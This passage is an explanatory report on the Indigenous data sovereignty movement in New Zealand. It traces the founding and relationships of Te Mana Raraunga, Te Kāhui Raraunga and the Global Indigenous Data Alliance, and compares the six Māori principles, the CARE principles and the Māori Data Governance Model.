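# Te Kāhui Raraunga, Te Mana Raraunga and the Indigenous Data Sovereignty Movement

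## How the organisations came about

Te Mana Raraunga, Te Kāhui Raraunga and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance work to give Indigenous peoples control over data about them. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, is an open network of volunteers in New Zealand, many of them academics, who campaign for Māori control of Māori data. Te Kāhui Raraunga is a New Zealand charitable trust that carries out data work for iwi (tribal) leaders. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which Te Mana Raraunga helped found, links national networks from several countries. The three are separate organisations, though Te Mana Raraunga and the iwi leaders have shared people almost from the start.

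### The terms

Māori are the Indigenous people of New Zealand and made up 16.5 percent of its population at the 2018 census. Iwi are their tribes, which *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand* (West, 2025) defines as large groups of people who descend from a common ancestor and have ties to a distinct territory. Hapū are subtribes within an iwi. These smaller kin groups were the main political units of traditional Māori society. Te Tiriti o Waitangi is the treaty that Māori and the British Crown signed in 1840. Today "the Crown" means the New Zealand state, including its ministers and agencies, as the other party to that treaty.

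Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga* bases the case for Māori control over data on Article 2 of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, which promises Māori control over their lands, resources and *taonga katoa* (all treasured things). On this argument, Māori knowledge is a taonga and data is integral to that knowledge, so data is also a taonga and Article 2 covers it. A sceptic would question the step from knowledge to data, since a recording of a tribal chant is more plainly a treasure than a spreadsheet of benefit payments. Sporle, Hudson and West (2020), in the chapter *Indigenous data and policy in Aotearoa New Zealand*, list questions a community can ask of any dataset: whether it comes from a significant Māori source, whether it could support Māori aspirations for their people or land, and whether it has more than one use. By these criteria, the case for Māori governance is much stronger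 for some datasets than for others.

The definitions in general use come from Te Mana Raraunga, and government bodies repeat them, as in the Tertiary Education Commission's *The principles of Māori data sovereignty* (2021). Māori data is digital or digitisable information or knowledge about or from Māori, including their language, culture, resources and environments. This covers water readings from a tribe's river as well as census forms. Māori data sovereignty means the inherent rights and interests that Māori have in the collection, ownership and use of such data. Māori data governance means the principles, structures, legal instruments and policies through which Māori act on those rights and exercise control.

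Indigenous data sovereignty is the same claim made for Indigenous peoples generally. "Data sovereignty" normally means that data comes under the law of the country that stores it, so records about a Māori family on a server in Sydney come under Australian law. In *Our Data, Our Sovereignty, Our Future*, Te Mana Raraunga argues that Indigenous data should instead come under the law of the nation it came from, which for Māori data means Māori governance.

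These concerns are separate from individual privacy. Stats NZ, the national statistics office, runs the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), a research database that links de-identified records on tax, health, education, justice and many other subjects. By 2020 it held more than 60 datasets. Suppose a researcher uses it to publish the imprisonment rate of one iwi beside the national rate. The figure identifies nobody, so no individual loses privacy, but an employer or a minister may hold it against any member of the iwi. The iwi also had no say in whether anyone calculated the rate or what they compared it with. Asking individuals for consent would not fix this, because a member can consent only to the use of her own record, not on behalf of the others. The law does little to help either, because the Privacy Act 2020 has no provisions for the rights of groups, as Royal Society Te Apārangi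 points out.

### From Canberra to a charter

Complaints like these are older than the organisations. First Nations in Canada drew up principles of ownership, control, access and possession for their data in the 1990s. At United Nations workshops in 2004, 2006 and 2010, Indigenous representatives objected that official statistics did not reflect how they saw the world and that they had little part in collecting them. Māori lacked an organisation that dealt specifically with data.

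Te Mana Raraunga has its origins in a workshop in Canberra in July 2015. Tahu Kukutai, a Māori demographer at the University of Waikato, and John Taylor, a population geographer at the Australian National University, hosted it, and the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia was a sponsor. The book that grew out of the workshop, *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Kukutai and Taylor, 2016), describes a gathering of scholars, Indigenous organisations and government staff from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They discussed what the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, implied for anyone who collects, owns or uses data about Indigenous peoples.

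The Māori participants also had a more local worry, the IDI. In the background notes to its charter, Te Mana Raraunga predicted that the database would probably replace the census eventually, and complained that nobody had made clear how it would benefit Māori or how Māori would govern their part of it. The prediction was fairly accurate. In June 2025 the network issued a statement on a minister's announcement that the government would scrap census enumeration.

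The first meeting in New Zealand on Māori data sovereignty took place on 19 October 2015 at Hopuhopu, in the Waikato region. The participants accepted the formation of Te Mana Raraunga, discussed what its charter should contain and named its working group Te Pokapū. By the winter of 2016 Te Pokapū had eleven members, including Kukutai, the research ethicist Maui Hudson, the health researcher Andrew Sporle and Kirikowhai Mikaere, a Māori data specialist. They did most of their work by email and Skype. Participants at a second meeting, at Papakura Marae in Auckland, approved the charter on 5 April 2016.

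The network therefore has two founding dates. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *History of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* gives 2015, which fits the Hopuhopu meeting. The other date, 2016, is counted from the charter.

Te Mana Raraunga's charter defined Māori data a little differently from the later version, as data that Māori produce or that is about Māori "and the environments we have relationships with". It opened participation to Māori and iwi data users, researchers, policymakers, businesses and community advocates who shared its aims. Members would offer their expertise to govern particular datasets only where necessary, "in the absence of mandated Māori governance entities", and the network would support the creation of protocols for iwi authority over data. This left room for a mandated body, and one had already existed for two months when the Papakura meeting approved the wording.

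### The iwi leaders form their own group

The heads of iwi meet four times a year at the National Iwi Chairs Forum. According to the forum's *He Korero Whakapapa*, it began when Sir Mark Solomon proposed bringing the chairs together in response to political rhetoric that portrayed Māori as unduly privileged. Thirty invitations went out, and thirty-six iwi came. The founders wanted a place for iwi to share knowledge and unite behind common causes, not a decision-making body. By August 2016 the forum had 72 member iwi, and it sometimes set up Iwi Leader Groups, each to work on a single issue such as fresh water.

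On 4 February 2016 Mikaere went to the Forum's meeting at Waitangi, gave a short presentation about Te Mana Raraunga and handed out copies of the draft charter. The iwi leaders then set up their own data group. Te Mana Raraunga's *Update* (2016) calls it the Iwi Data Leadership Group, but it is now usually called the Data Iwi Leaders Group. Will Edwards, of the iwi Ngāruahine, chaired it, and a technical group of iwi advisers supported it. The Iwi Chairs Forum's newsletter, *ICF Panui August 2016* (2016), confirms that the group formed at Waitangi that February.

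Mikaere's talk may well have encouraged the iwi leaders' decision, but the evidence does not show that it was the cause. The network recorded the presentation and the decision one after the other without claiming credit. The leaders' explanation is that iwi needed to make better use of data for their development and to take up data matters with the Crown, which they could have concluded without outside prompting. They saw the draft charter of an existing Māori data network and still chose to have a separate group under their own control.

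In the same update, Te Mana Raraunga reported that its working group backed "separate but related advocacy" by the two bodies, and promised the new group continuing conversation and support. The Forum invited the network back to give an update at its May meeting in Rotorua. A year later, Te Mana Raraunga's *Update* (2017) added that Mikaere headed the iwi leaders' Technical Advisory Group. She had introduced the network to the iwi chairs and was still on the network's working group.

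The work of the two bodies in 2016 shows how they were "separate but related". By August the iwi leaders had confirmed a formal partnership group with the Ministers of Finance, Statistics and Land Information. They were pressing the Crown to finish a review of how official statistics classify iwi, in time for the 2018 census and in a form that other departments could use. The network had won a place in a Stats NZ pilot to work with iwi on maps of their territories and build these into the IDI. Sporle had a voting seat on the executive of a university-led health data network. Other members were organising a symposium for November and writing an audit tool that organisations could use to check data-sharing agreements against the charter. A plan for a Māori legal perspective on reform of the Statistics Act and the Privacy Act had made no progress by 2017, partly because the government's own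 reviews were running late.

Sporle and colleagues later described this as a division of labour, using terms from the charter. Tribal leaders handled *mana*, or governance, by dealing with ministers, while the network and the leaders' technical advisers handled *mahi*, or operations, by dealing with agencies. This matches what each group was doing, but it is an insider account, as Sporle and Hudson both sat on the network's working group. The charter itself uses *mana* and *mahi* as headings for two sets of Māori values and does not assign either to a particular organisation.

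### A trust and a global alliance

The 2018 census, which the iwi leaders had been preparing for, went badly. Stats NZ collected individual forms from only 68.2 percent of Māori, down from 85.5 percent in 2013, according to Te Mana Raraunga's *Public Statements & Newsletters*. The results included no iwi data good enough to publish. In December 2018 the Data Iwi Leaders Group brought together Māori with an interest in data in Rotorua to decide how they should help design a system of Māori data governance with the Crown. The following year the group signed a Mana Ōrite agreement with Stats NZ, under which each side's knowledge and views carry equal weight. Sporle and colleagues trace that agreement to the group's search for a remedy after the census. The cover note to Stats NZ's *Mana Ōrite Relationship Agreement* (2021) gives a compatible explanation, attributing it to several years of engagement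 between the two sides.

The signing took place on 30 October 2019, and Te Kāhui Raraunga dates from the same year. On Te Whata, its data website for iwi, the trust says its purpose is to carry out work on behalf of the Data Iwi Leaders Group. The Charities Register lists it as Te Kāhui Raraunga Charitable Trust, registered on 22 November 2019. Rikirangi Gage, who was on Te Mana Raraunga's working group in 2016, is listed as a trustee from the day of the signing.

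The timing makes practical sense because an incorporated trust can hold money and own property, whereas a subgroup of a forum that was never meant to take decisions is awkward to fund or contract with. Te Kāhui Raraunga soon did both. It owns the copyright in Te Whata, and Stats NZ resourced the site's initial development under the agreement. In 2020 the trust led the design work with 16 Crown agencies that produced its Māori Data Governance Model of 2023.

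The Global Indigenous Data Alliance grew out of relationships, mostly between researchers who kept meeting at conferences. In May 2016 Kukutai, Hudson and Sporle spoke on a panel at the University of Hawaii with colleagues from the United States and from a centre for Sámi research in Sweden. Te Mana Raraunga's working group also organised a meeting there, at which people from New Zealand, Hawaii, the United States and Australia unanimously supported an international network. The network was then just a mailing list, which the US Indigenous Data Sovereignty Network ran from the University of Arizona.

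On 5 October 2016 the US network and the university's Native Nations Institute hosted an Indigenous Open Data Summit in Madrid, with sixteen presenters (Native Nations Institute, *Making research relevant*, 2016). Te Mana Raraunga hosted the next gathering, in Auckland that November. The organisers also set up an interest group under the Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing. In the group's charter (Research Data Alliance, 2017), they described their cooperation as informal and "somewhat adhoc". The group's four co-chairs were Hudson, Stephanie Russo Carroll from the United States, Maggie Walter from Australia and Per Axelsson from Sweden. In 2018 the group held a workshop in Botswana to draft principles for Indigenous data, which became the CARE principles.

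In April 2019, US experts, tribal leaders and data practitioners met at Arizona State University in Tempe. The Udall Center's *2024 US Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Governance Summit* (2024) dates the founding of the Alliance to a few months later. The meeting was national, though, and the mailing list probably did more to keep the international group together.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) was founded at a workshop in Oñati, in Spain's Basque Country, on 11 and 12 July 2019. Walter and the American sociologist Desi Rodriguez-Lonebear convened the workshop, which had participants from seven countries. GIDA names Te Mana Raraunga among the networks represented there and does not mention the iwi leaders' group. The participants agreed that the UN Declaration was a necessary but insufficient foundation for their rights in data, and that laws on personal privacy did not protect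 Indigenous peoples as groups. They thought national networks were still the right bodies to act for their own peoples, but that somebody had to argue the shared case internationally. Kukutai, Carroll and Walter call the alliance a "network of networks" in IWGIA's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2020). Its acronym is also the Basque word for "guide".

The Alliance and the CARE principles launched publicly on 13 September 2019, twelve years to the day after the UN adopted the Declaration. The date fell in Māori Language Week, and the press release and the workshop's communiqué came out in Māori and English.

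## Whom each organisation speaks for, and the people they share

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance leaves each country's affairs to its national network, so within New Zealand the two organisations that can claim to speak for Māori on data are Te Kāhui Raraunga and Te Mana Raraunga. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust, has a mandate from iwi through the leaders it works for. Te Mana Raraunga, a network, has no such mandate and relies on its members' expertise and their freedom to say what they think.

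### The mandate from iwi

If Māori data is a taonga protected by Te Tiriti, authority over it belongs to hapū and iwi, the Crown's treaty partners, and a group of researchers cannot exercise that authority for them, however expert they are. This is the best argument for an iwi-mandated body. The Data Iwi Leaders Group has its mandate from the National Iwi Chairs Forum, which included 77 iwi in February 2024, according to Ngāti Kahungunu's *Rangatiratanga Wananga* (2024). The chairs answer to their own iwi, so an iwi member who dislikes the leaders' work on data at least knows whom to complain to. Te Whata's *About* page lists six representatives on the Data Iwi Leaders Group, from seven tribal groupings that include Ngāpuhi, Ngāti Porou and Waikato-Tainui.

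This standing allowed the leaders to sign Mana Ōrite agreements with Stats NZ in 2019 and the Department of Internal Affairs in 2021. Both agreements give the two sides' views equal weight, or "equal explanatory power". Stats NZ and the leaders called their agreement the first of its kind between iwi and the Crown, and they ask anyone who wants to quote it to contact them. The text of the Internal Affairs agreement is public and gives more detail about what such an agreement involves.

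Internal Affairs matters because its chief executive is also the Government Chief Digital Officer, who leads on digital services across the public sector. In its agreement with the leaders, the department recognises their mandate and agrees to give iwi, hapū and Māori organisations more say in the design of digital systems. The leaders agree to provide advice, "constructive challenge" and help in building relationships with iwi. The two sides set a work programme each year and meet twice a year. They consult each other, where reasonably possible, before releasing information directly related to the agreement. If a dispute arises, they first discuss it face to face, following Māori custom.

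These are mostly promises about conduct. If the department wanted to buy a system that the leaders opposed, it would have to hear their objection and treat their reasoning as valid, but the agreement would not prevent the purchase. The department keeps its statutory powers, and it "may" provide money or staff, with no minimum amount. Equal respect for both views has some value to people whose views officials used to ignore, but it gives them much less power than an equal vote would.

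Both agreements appear to stand in 2026, though the evidence is thin. The Internal Affairs agreement has no end date and provides for a review every three years, so the first was due in mid-2024. A government website still lists the agreement but doesn't mention a review or renewal. In September 2024, Stats NZ's *Census Release Of Iwi Data A Significant Resource For Te Whata* described the release of new iwi figures from the 2023 census as work under the agency's own agreement, which shows that agreement was in use two years ago.

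In November 2020 the Data Iwi Leaders Group and the trust launched Te Whata, a website that gathers census, education and other figures into a page for each iwi. They launched it because iwi found it difficult to get data about themselves from government agencies, and often could not recognise themselves in the data they received. An iwi's governing authority can nominate up to two information managers, who choose which indicators come first and write the accompanying text. By 2025 the trust had held two large workshops in Rotorua for more than 80 iwi information practitioners, according to Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga (2025), the national Māori research centre.

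Te Pā Tūwatawata, which the trust launched in May 2026, is a bigger undertaking, and probably too big for volunteers to run in their spare time. The name refers to a palisaded village. Waatea News' *Māori-Owned Data Network Launches In Push For Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes it as the country's first decentralised, Māori-owned data storage network. It has seven physical sites and an initial capacity of 11 petabytes (11 million gigabytes). McRoberts (2026), in *Māori data finds its fortress*, reports that millions of dollars have gone into it and that the first customers were lining up. Iwi, hapū and other Māori organisations can keep their records there instead of renting space from a foreign company.

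The trust's income has varied widely. The Charities Register's *Charity Summary* shows income of NZ$1.5 million in the trust's first financial year and a peak of $10.7 million in the year to June 2023. In the year to June 2026 the trust took in $5,143,643 and spent $5,204,505, a small deficit. Its income had fallen by 43 percent in a year, just as it was opening a storage network that will need maintenance. At least some of its money has come from the Crown, since Stats NZ funded Te Whata.

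### The case for an open network

Te Mana Raraunga has no government contract of that size to lose, so if Stats NZ runs a census badly, the network's members can criticise it immediately, without consulting 77 iwi or worrying about next year's work programme. They also have the training to recognise problems with a census. In July 2018 they warned that the census might reach fewer than 80 percent of Māori, months before Stats NZ published a much worse figure.

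Anyone who agrees with Te Mana Raraunga's charter can join without an iwi's nomination. In its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter* (2020), the network said it had over 100 researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs. Some members know about genetics, machine learning or electoral rolls, subjects on which an iwi chair would need an adviser.

Te Mana Raraunga is open, but its members do not vote on everything. According to its *Submissions* page, people from the working group lead the writing of submissions, starting from the network's principles, and invite members with relevant expertise to meetings with officials. The day-to-day part of the working group has ten people, eight of whom teach or do research at universities. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the network describes its work as *mahi aroha*, voluntary work, and warns that replies may take time because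 everyone has another job.

The network's independence has limits too. The publicly funded Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga and two Swedish research funders helped pay for its 2016 summit in Auckland, and several of its founders have done research for government agencies. Crown money has not kept the iwi leaders quiet either. The NZ Herald reported that, through the trust, they challenged the government's use of overseas data storage. The network is probably freer to speak, but the difference is one of degree.

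| | Te Kāhui Raraunga | Te Mana Raraunga |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Incorporated charitable trust | Network with a charter |
| Decision-makers | Three trustees, working for the Data Iwi Leaders Group | Volunteer working group, with former members as advisers |
| Source of authority | Mandate from the National Iwi Chairs Forum | Members' expertise and shared charter |
| Funding | $5.14 million income, $5.20 million spending (year to June 2026) | Unpaid work, with some grants and sponsorship |
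| Workforce | Staff and technical advisers | Volunteers with other jobs |
| Main activities | Data services, training for iwi, work with agencies | Advocacy, submissions, public education, making connections |

### How a trust can be independent and an "operational arm"

Two descriptions of the trust seem to contradict each other, but both are right because they concern different relationships. Salzburg Global's *Kirikowhai Mikaere*, a profile of the woman who runs the trust, calls it an "independent trust". Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, describing her job, calls the trust the "operational arm" of the Data Iwi Leaders Group.

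The trust is a separate legal body that has its own trustees and files its own accounts. Its trustees must pursue its registered purposes, which are to improve the well-being of Māori and to help iwi, hapū and whānau (families) get and use data. The trust is also separate from the government, which seems to be what Mathieson (2026) meant by describing Te Pā Tūwatawata as independent of government sites in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*.

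In practice the trust exists to do the iwi leaders' work. Te Whata's page lists four of the group's six representatives as members of the trust's board. The page is evidently a few years old, because the Charities Register now lists only three trustees, Rāhui Papa (chair), Rikirangi Gage and Liana Poutu. Karen Vercoe, a trustee until March 2024, signed both Mana Ōrite agreements as chair of the iwi leaders' group. In their cover note to the first agreement, Vercoe and the head of Stats NZ described the group as "operating as" the trust.

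The trust is independent of the Crown but hardly of the iwi leaders, and its claim to speak for anyone depends on the leaders' backing. If they withdrew their support, the trust would still be a charity and own Te Whata's website, but it would have no claim to represent iwi.

### The people they share

The network and the trust look less like rivals because Kirikowhai Mikaere helped found the network and leads the trust. She is also the iwi leaders' chief technical adviser. She has experience on the Crown's side too, first as a senior adviser to the Government Statistician and later as a member of the programme board for the 2023 census.

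Tahu Kukutai helped found the network and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, and she is the lead author of the trust's Māori Data Governance Model. At least four of the Model's seven authors have belonged to the network's working group: Kukutai, Mikaere, the mathematician Caleb Moses and the health researcher Donna Cormack. In December 2025 Kukutai gave evidence to the Waitangi Tribunal, the standing commission that hears Māori claims against the Crown. In the *Brief of Evidence of Professor Tahu Kukutai* (2025), she introduced herself as a founder of the network and the Alliance and recommended the trust's Model to the Crown.

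Maui Hudson is also a founder of the network and the Alliance, and he co-wrote the CARE principles. He does not appear to hold any formal role in the trust. His biography in Te Mana Raraunga's *The People Involved* mentions none, and the Charities Register does not list him among its present or past officers. But he has had tribal responsibilities. In 2018 he sat on the Whakatōhea Māori Trust Board and was a director of two of its companies, so he does not quite fit the contrast between iwi representatives and individual experts.

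The overlap in people makes it easy for the bodies to work together. But an official who hears the same advice from the network and the trust should not count it as two independent opinions, since some of the same people may have written both.

That may be changing. Kukutai and Hudson now belong to Te Pae Onamata, the network's circle of advisers, while Te Pae Anamata does the daily work. Its ten members include Kiri West, the political scientist Lara Greaves and Logan Hamley, a researcher at a health centre owned by the iwi Ngāti Hauiti. None of the ten mentions a post with the trust in their biography, and Mikaere is no longer listed on the page. The newer members still use the trust's work, but that is a looser tie than having helped to write it. West, for example, used its Model as the guiding framework for her 2025 study of New Zealand's data systems.

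### Who may speak for Māori data

On 9 May 2018, researchers, iwi and hapū representatives and young people met at Victoria University of Wellington to discuss the future of Māori data. *Māori Data Futures* (Hazel and Martin, 2018) reports that some participants wanted a national representative collective. In response, it states that the Data Iwi Leaders Group already had a mandate from the Forum and its 75 affiliated iwi, while Te Mana Raraunga was "an established network of individuals".

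The iwi leaders' group had co-hosted the meeting, and Mikaere facilitated it and gave the authors guidance, so the reply is not fully independent. It is also incomplete, because the people who asked for a representative collective were in a room with leading members of both organisations and apparently still thought something was missing. The young people also complained that there was "too much Waikato on the panel". Although the network is open, all three speakers in the main presentations, including Kukutai and Hudson, worked at the University of Waikato.

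Hapū have perhaps the best grounds for objecting to an iwi monopoly. The Internal Affairs agreement names both iwi and hapū as the Crown's treaty partners, but the Forum is a meeting of iwi chairs. In February 2024 Te Arawa, one of the groupings with a seat on the data leaders' group, declared that final decisions about taonga rest "exclusively with whānau, hapū, and iwi". The declaration was about government policy in general and did not mention data, but anyone who holds that data is a taonga has to accept that it covers data too. On that view, the Forum can coordinate and negotiate but cannot make the final decisions about a hapū's records.

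The iwi leaders' agreement with Internal Affairs is not exclusive and does not replace any iwi's own relationship with the Crown, and the Forum acknowledges the *mana motuhake* (autonomy) of each iwi. Some iwi have gone to Stats NZ directly. Ngaa Rauru Kiitahi signed a relationship agreement with the agency in 2023, which Stats NZ's *Celebrating The Strength Of Iwi Partnerships Through Te Takapou Tupua* describes as a commitment to understand the iwi's own data needs. Ngāti Apakura formed a partnership with Stats NZ in March 2026 to find its scattered descendants. Waatea News' *Ngāti Apakura Partners With Stats NZ to Reconnect Whānau Through Data* (2026) reports that neighbouring iwi had absorbed many Ngāti Apakura families over the years. The statistics may therefore count some descendants under another iwi, which would make it hard for a national body to act for them.

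Iwi outside the Forum never gave the data leaders a mandate, but Te Whata includes them if they are on the official statistical list of iwi. The trust responds in Te Whata's *Iwi Data & Iwi Information Managers* that it owns the site but the iwi own the data. Any listed iwi may nominate managers, whether or not it belongs to the Forum, and the trust will hide the page of an iwi that is "absolutely opposed" to it. This is fair, though it puts the burden on the iwi to object. Where two authorities claim to lead the same iwi, the trust asks them to settle it and nominate someone jointly. This sensibly avoids choosing between them, but a divided iwi could wait a long time for a manager.

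The mandate is weaker still for Māori who have little to do with their iwi. A woman in Auckland may know she is Māori but not which iwi her grandparents came from. Statistics on people of Māori descent can include her, but she will not be in any iwi's figures, and no iwi chair answers to her. The trust's purposes do cover Māori generally, and the 2020 design process for its Model included national Māori leaders, Māori organisations and individual experts as well as iwi. Some of those participants might well have expressed her views, but she would have had no part in choosing them. The network would welcome her if she agreed with its charter, but it could not claim to represent her either.

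A further difficulty is that more than one people may have a claim to govern data about Māori with Pacific ancestry. In 2023, 90,648 Pacific people in New Zealand also identified as Māori, about a fifth of the Pacific population. Among Pacific children under 15, the share was about a third. Smith and Paranihi-Anae (2025), in *Intersecting Whakapapa*, ask who makes decisions about data for a family that has no connection to an iwi and identifies more strongly with its Pacific side. They want arrangements that recognise both Māori and Pacific authority, and they doubt that Māori data sovereignty alone is enough. Their objection therefore applies to the network's principles as much as to the trust's mandate. Other groups can also be overlooked. King (2026), in *Poipoia Te Kākano Kia Puāwai*, found that the literature gave less attention to the priorities of Māori children, disabled Māori and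 *takatāpui* (Māori of diverse sexualities and genders).

The iwi leaders have the better claim where the data describes an iwi as a group, such as the imprisonment rate of its members or the state of its river. Their claim is weaker where the data is less closely tied to iwi, such as data on the health of disabled Māori in the cities. The network may have more expertise there, which is a reason to hear its views but doesn't give it the right to decide. Its founders seem to have accepted this, since their charter defers to mandated Māori bodies.

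The network does not think the problem is solved, however. In its answers to common questions, updated since the census announcement of June 2025, it still complains that New Zealand lacks a representative data governance partnership with "clear lines of accountability back to Māori/Iwi". The complaint is about the whole system and does not single out the trust. Still, the first Mana Ōrite agreement was by then more than five years old, and the network evidently did not think it was enough.

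On 10 February 2025 the network held a one-day strategy meeting at the University of Waikato. Kukutai, Hudson and Andrew Sporle spoke as founders, and small groups discussed what the network should do after its first ten years. Te Mana Raraunga's *Gatherings* reports that members wanted the network to keep making submissions, hold the Crown to account and act as a "matchmaker" between people who need help and people who can give it. They also said it needed to consider its structure and its relationship with Te Kāhui Raraunga.

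The network has been active since then. Two working group members helped organise a global conference, held in Canberra from 31 March to 3 April 2025, that drew more than 280 Indigenous participants. Te Pae Anamata contributed to a webinar on Indigenous data and AI in April 2026. That August, Greaves, Hamley and their colleague Nicole Edwards published a special journal issue for the network's tenth anniversary, according to Whakauae's *Te Pā Raraunga and Māori Data Sovereignty Special* (2026). The division of the working group into daily workers and advisers may partly answer the question of structure, but the network does not say when it happened. The network does not appear to have announced any decision on its relationship with the trust.

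## How the CARE principles and the Māori frameworks fit together

Te Mana Raraunga and Te Kāhui Raraunga have not yet settled how they relate to each other, but their main texts on data fit together fairly well. Te Mana Raraunga issued its six principles of Māori data sovereignty in October 2018. The CARE principles followed in September 2019, and Te Kāhui Raraunga's Māori Data Governance Model in 2023. Some of the same people worked on all three texts, which have much the same aims. They differ more in how precisely they set out a data holder's duties, and only the Model deals at any length with who could enforce those duties.

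### What the three texts ask for

Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) is a short brief that names six Māori values, with two or three practical rules under each:

- *Rangatiratanga* (authority): Māori have an inherent right to control Māori data, and holders should store it in New Zealand whenever possible.
- *Whakapapa* (relationships): holders should record where data came from, who collected it and why, and should use categories that suit Māori needs.
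- *Whanaungatanga* (obligations): holders answer to the people the data came from, and a group's rights will sometimes outweigh an individual's.
- *Kotahitanga* (collective benefit): Māori should gain from the data, individually and together, and should have a trained workforce to manage it.
- *Manaakitanga* (reciprocity): collection needs free, prior and informed consent, and analysts should avoid work that stigmatises or blames Māori.
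- *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship): Māori decide which data is open and which is restricted.

A hospital that followed these rules literally might have to move its servers, ask for patients' iwi on its admission forms and let Māori decide which of its datasets researchers may access. But the brief does not specify which Māori the hospital should ask, or what happens if it doesn't follow the rules.

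The CARE principles came out of a problem with open science. In 2016 a group of scientists published the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. A botanist who puts a plant's DNA sequence in a public database, in a standard format and with a permanent identifier, has followed much of FAIR, even if the plant came from a tribe's forest and nobody asked the tribe.

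The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) adds rules about people and purpose. The tribe should share in any benefit (collective benefit) and have a say over how the data is collected and used (authority to control). The botanist should show publicly how the work helps the tribe and support its data skills and language (responsibility). The tribe should be the one to judge harms and benefits, and the database entry should state the data's origin and any limits on reuse (ethics). The Alliance wants the botanist to follow both FAIR and CARE.

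Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023), in *Māori Data Governance Model*, write mainly for the New Zealand public service, though also for Māori organisations that hold data themselves. They start from five values. Agencies should care for data as a taonga, return Māori and iwi data to Māori and iwi, answer for their decisions, use data to do good, and dismantle colonial structures in data systems. Eight pillars (*pou*) then cover the practical work:

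1. skills and staff
2. infrastructure, such as servers and software
3. collection
4. privacy and security
5. access and sharing, including the return of data to Māori
6. use and reuse, including by algorithms
7. quality and common standards
8. classification, which supports the other seven

Each pillar has its own actions and guiding questions. Agencies should treat the pillars as a set, so a ministry cannot collect data and neglect protecting it. Non-Māori may use Māori data under the Model, but on conditions that everyone can see.

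The authority layer sits above the pillars and has no real counterpart in the other two texts. One option is a Chief Māori Data Steward with standing equal to the Government Chief Data Steward, who has traditionally been the head of Stats NZ. Other options include audits, public registers of breaches, conditions in procurement contracts and targets in chief executives' performance agreements. Kukutai and colleagues warn that without such powers, the Model could end up "diluted to voluntary guidance".

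| | Six principles | CARE | Māori Data Governance Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Te Tiriti and the UN Declaration | UN Declaration | Te Tiriti, with the UN Declaration in support |
| Intended users | Anyone who holds or uses Māori data | Holders and users of Indigenous data anywhere | Public agencies and Māori organisations |
| Level of detail | Six values with short rules | Four principles with three parts each | Actions and questions under eight pillars |
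| Storage location | In New Zealand whenever possible | No rule | In New Zealand, with a possible ban on sending some data overseas |

The legal bases differ in reach and force. The UN Declaration applies to Indigenous peoples everywhere but does not bind states. Te Tiriti applies only in New Zealand, but the Public Service Act 2020 requires public servants there to support the Crown's relationships with Māori under it, so they can't easily dismiss an argument based on Te Tiriti as irrelevant to their work.

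It is still an argument, though. In a 2021 report on a Pacific trade agreement, the Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown had a heightened duty to protect Māori interests in the digital domain, but it did not say which kinds of data are taonga. Kukutai and colleagues concede that no existing law fully provides for Māori rights in data.

### Who borrowed from whom

The US Indigenous Data Sovereignty Network took much of the rights language in its 2016 founding documents from Te Mana Raraunga's charter, according to its *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Summary* (2025). CARE also borrowed from Te Mana Raraunga. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) describes how the drafters met in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, weeks after Te Mana Raraunga published its six principles. The organisers had analysed nine existing frameworks, six of them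 Indigenous, including Te Mana Raraunga's. Participants felt that FAIR and similar rules already covered the data itself, so they concentrated on people and purpose. Maui Hudson co-led the workshop, and Tahu Kukutai, Donna Cormack and Andrew Sporle commented on the draft, according to the acknowledgements on the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* page.

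The CARE principles borrow wording from Te Mana Raraunga's principles of Māori data sovereignty. Both contain "Data ecosystems shall be designed and function in ways that enable", followed by "Indigenous Peoples" in CARE and "Māori" in the earlier text. Their clauses on building a data workforce are also nearly the same.

But CARE leaves out some of the network's most demanding rules. It has no rule about where to store data, and it doesn't say that a group's rights can outweigh an individual's. It gives Indigenous peoples an active role in deciding who gets access, whereas the network's principles let Māori decide which data should be open and which restricted. Some of these differences were probably unavoidable, since a rule about keeping data onshore is simpler for Māori than for the Sámi, whose homeland crosses four countries.

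The Model takes its definitions of Māori data sovereignty and governance almost word for word from Te Mana Raraunga, but its definition of Māori data adds data "connected to" Māori. Kukutai and colleagues thank the Alliance for comments on drafts and credit the First Nations data governance model in Canada as an inspiration for the pillars.

They also adopted a distinction between "governance of data" and "data for governance", citing the Global Indigenous Data Alliance and *Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Rodriguez-Lonebear and Martinez, 2019). In that American article, data for governance is the information a tribe needs to run its affairs, such as an accurate count of its citizens. Governance of data is the tribe's control over its information, such as its enrolment records. The Alliance's slide set *The CARE Principles* (2025) traces the idea to a 2016 work by Diane Smith. CARE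 lists both phrases under authority to control.

The Model uses the same terms differently. Governance of data means Māori authority over data that the government holds, and data for governance means systems that iwi and hapū run themselves, outside government. If an iwi keeps its membership register on its own servers, its control of the register would be governance of data in the American usage but data for governance in the Model. This could easily confuse someone who reads both, but the Model's definitions help in working out who has to act. Governance of data requires agencies to give up some control, while data for governance mostly requires money and skilled people. The Model deals with governance of data and leaves data for governance to a later phase, which it expects the Crown to help pay for.

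### Why the Māori side wrote the Model

The idea of a single model for the whole public service came out of the Mana Ōrite agreement with Stats NZ. In its July 2020 plan, *Co-designing Māori Data Governance*, Stats NZ complained that agencies were setting up separate Māori advisory groups and overloading the few available experts. The plan scheduled workshops for September and October and a final report for December.

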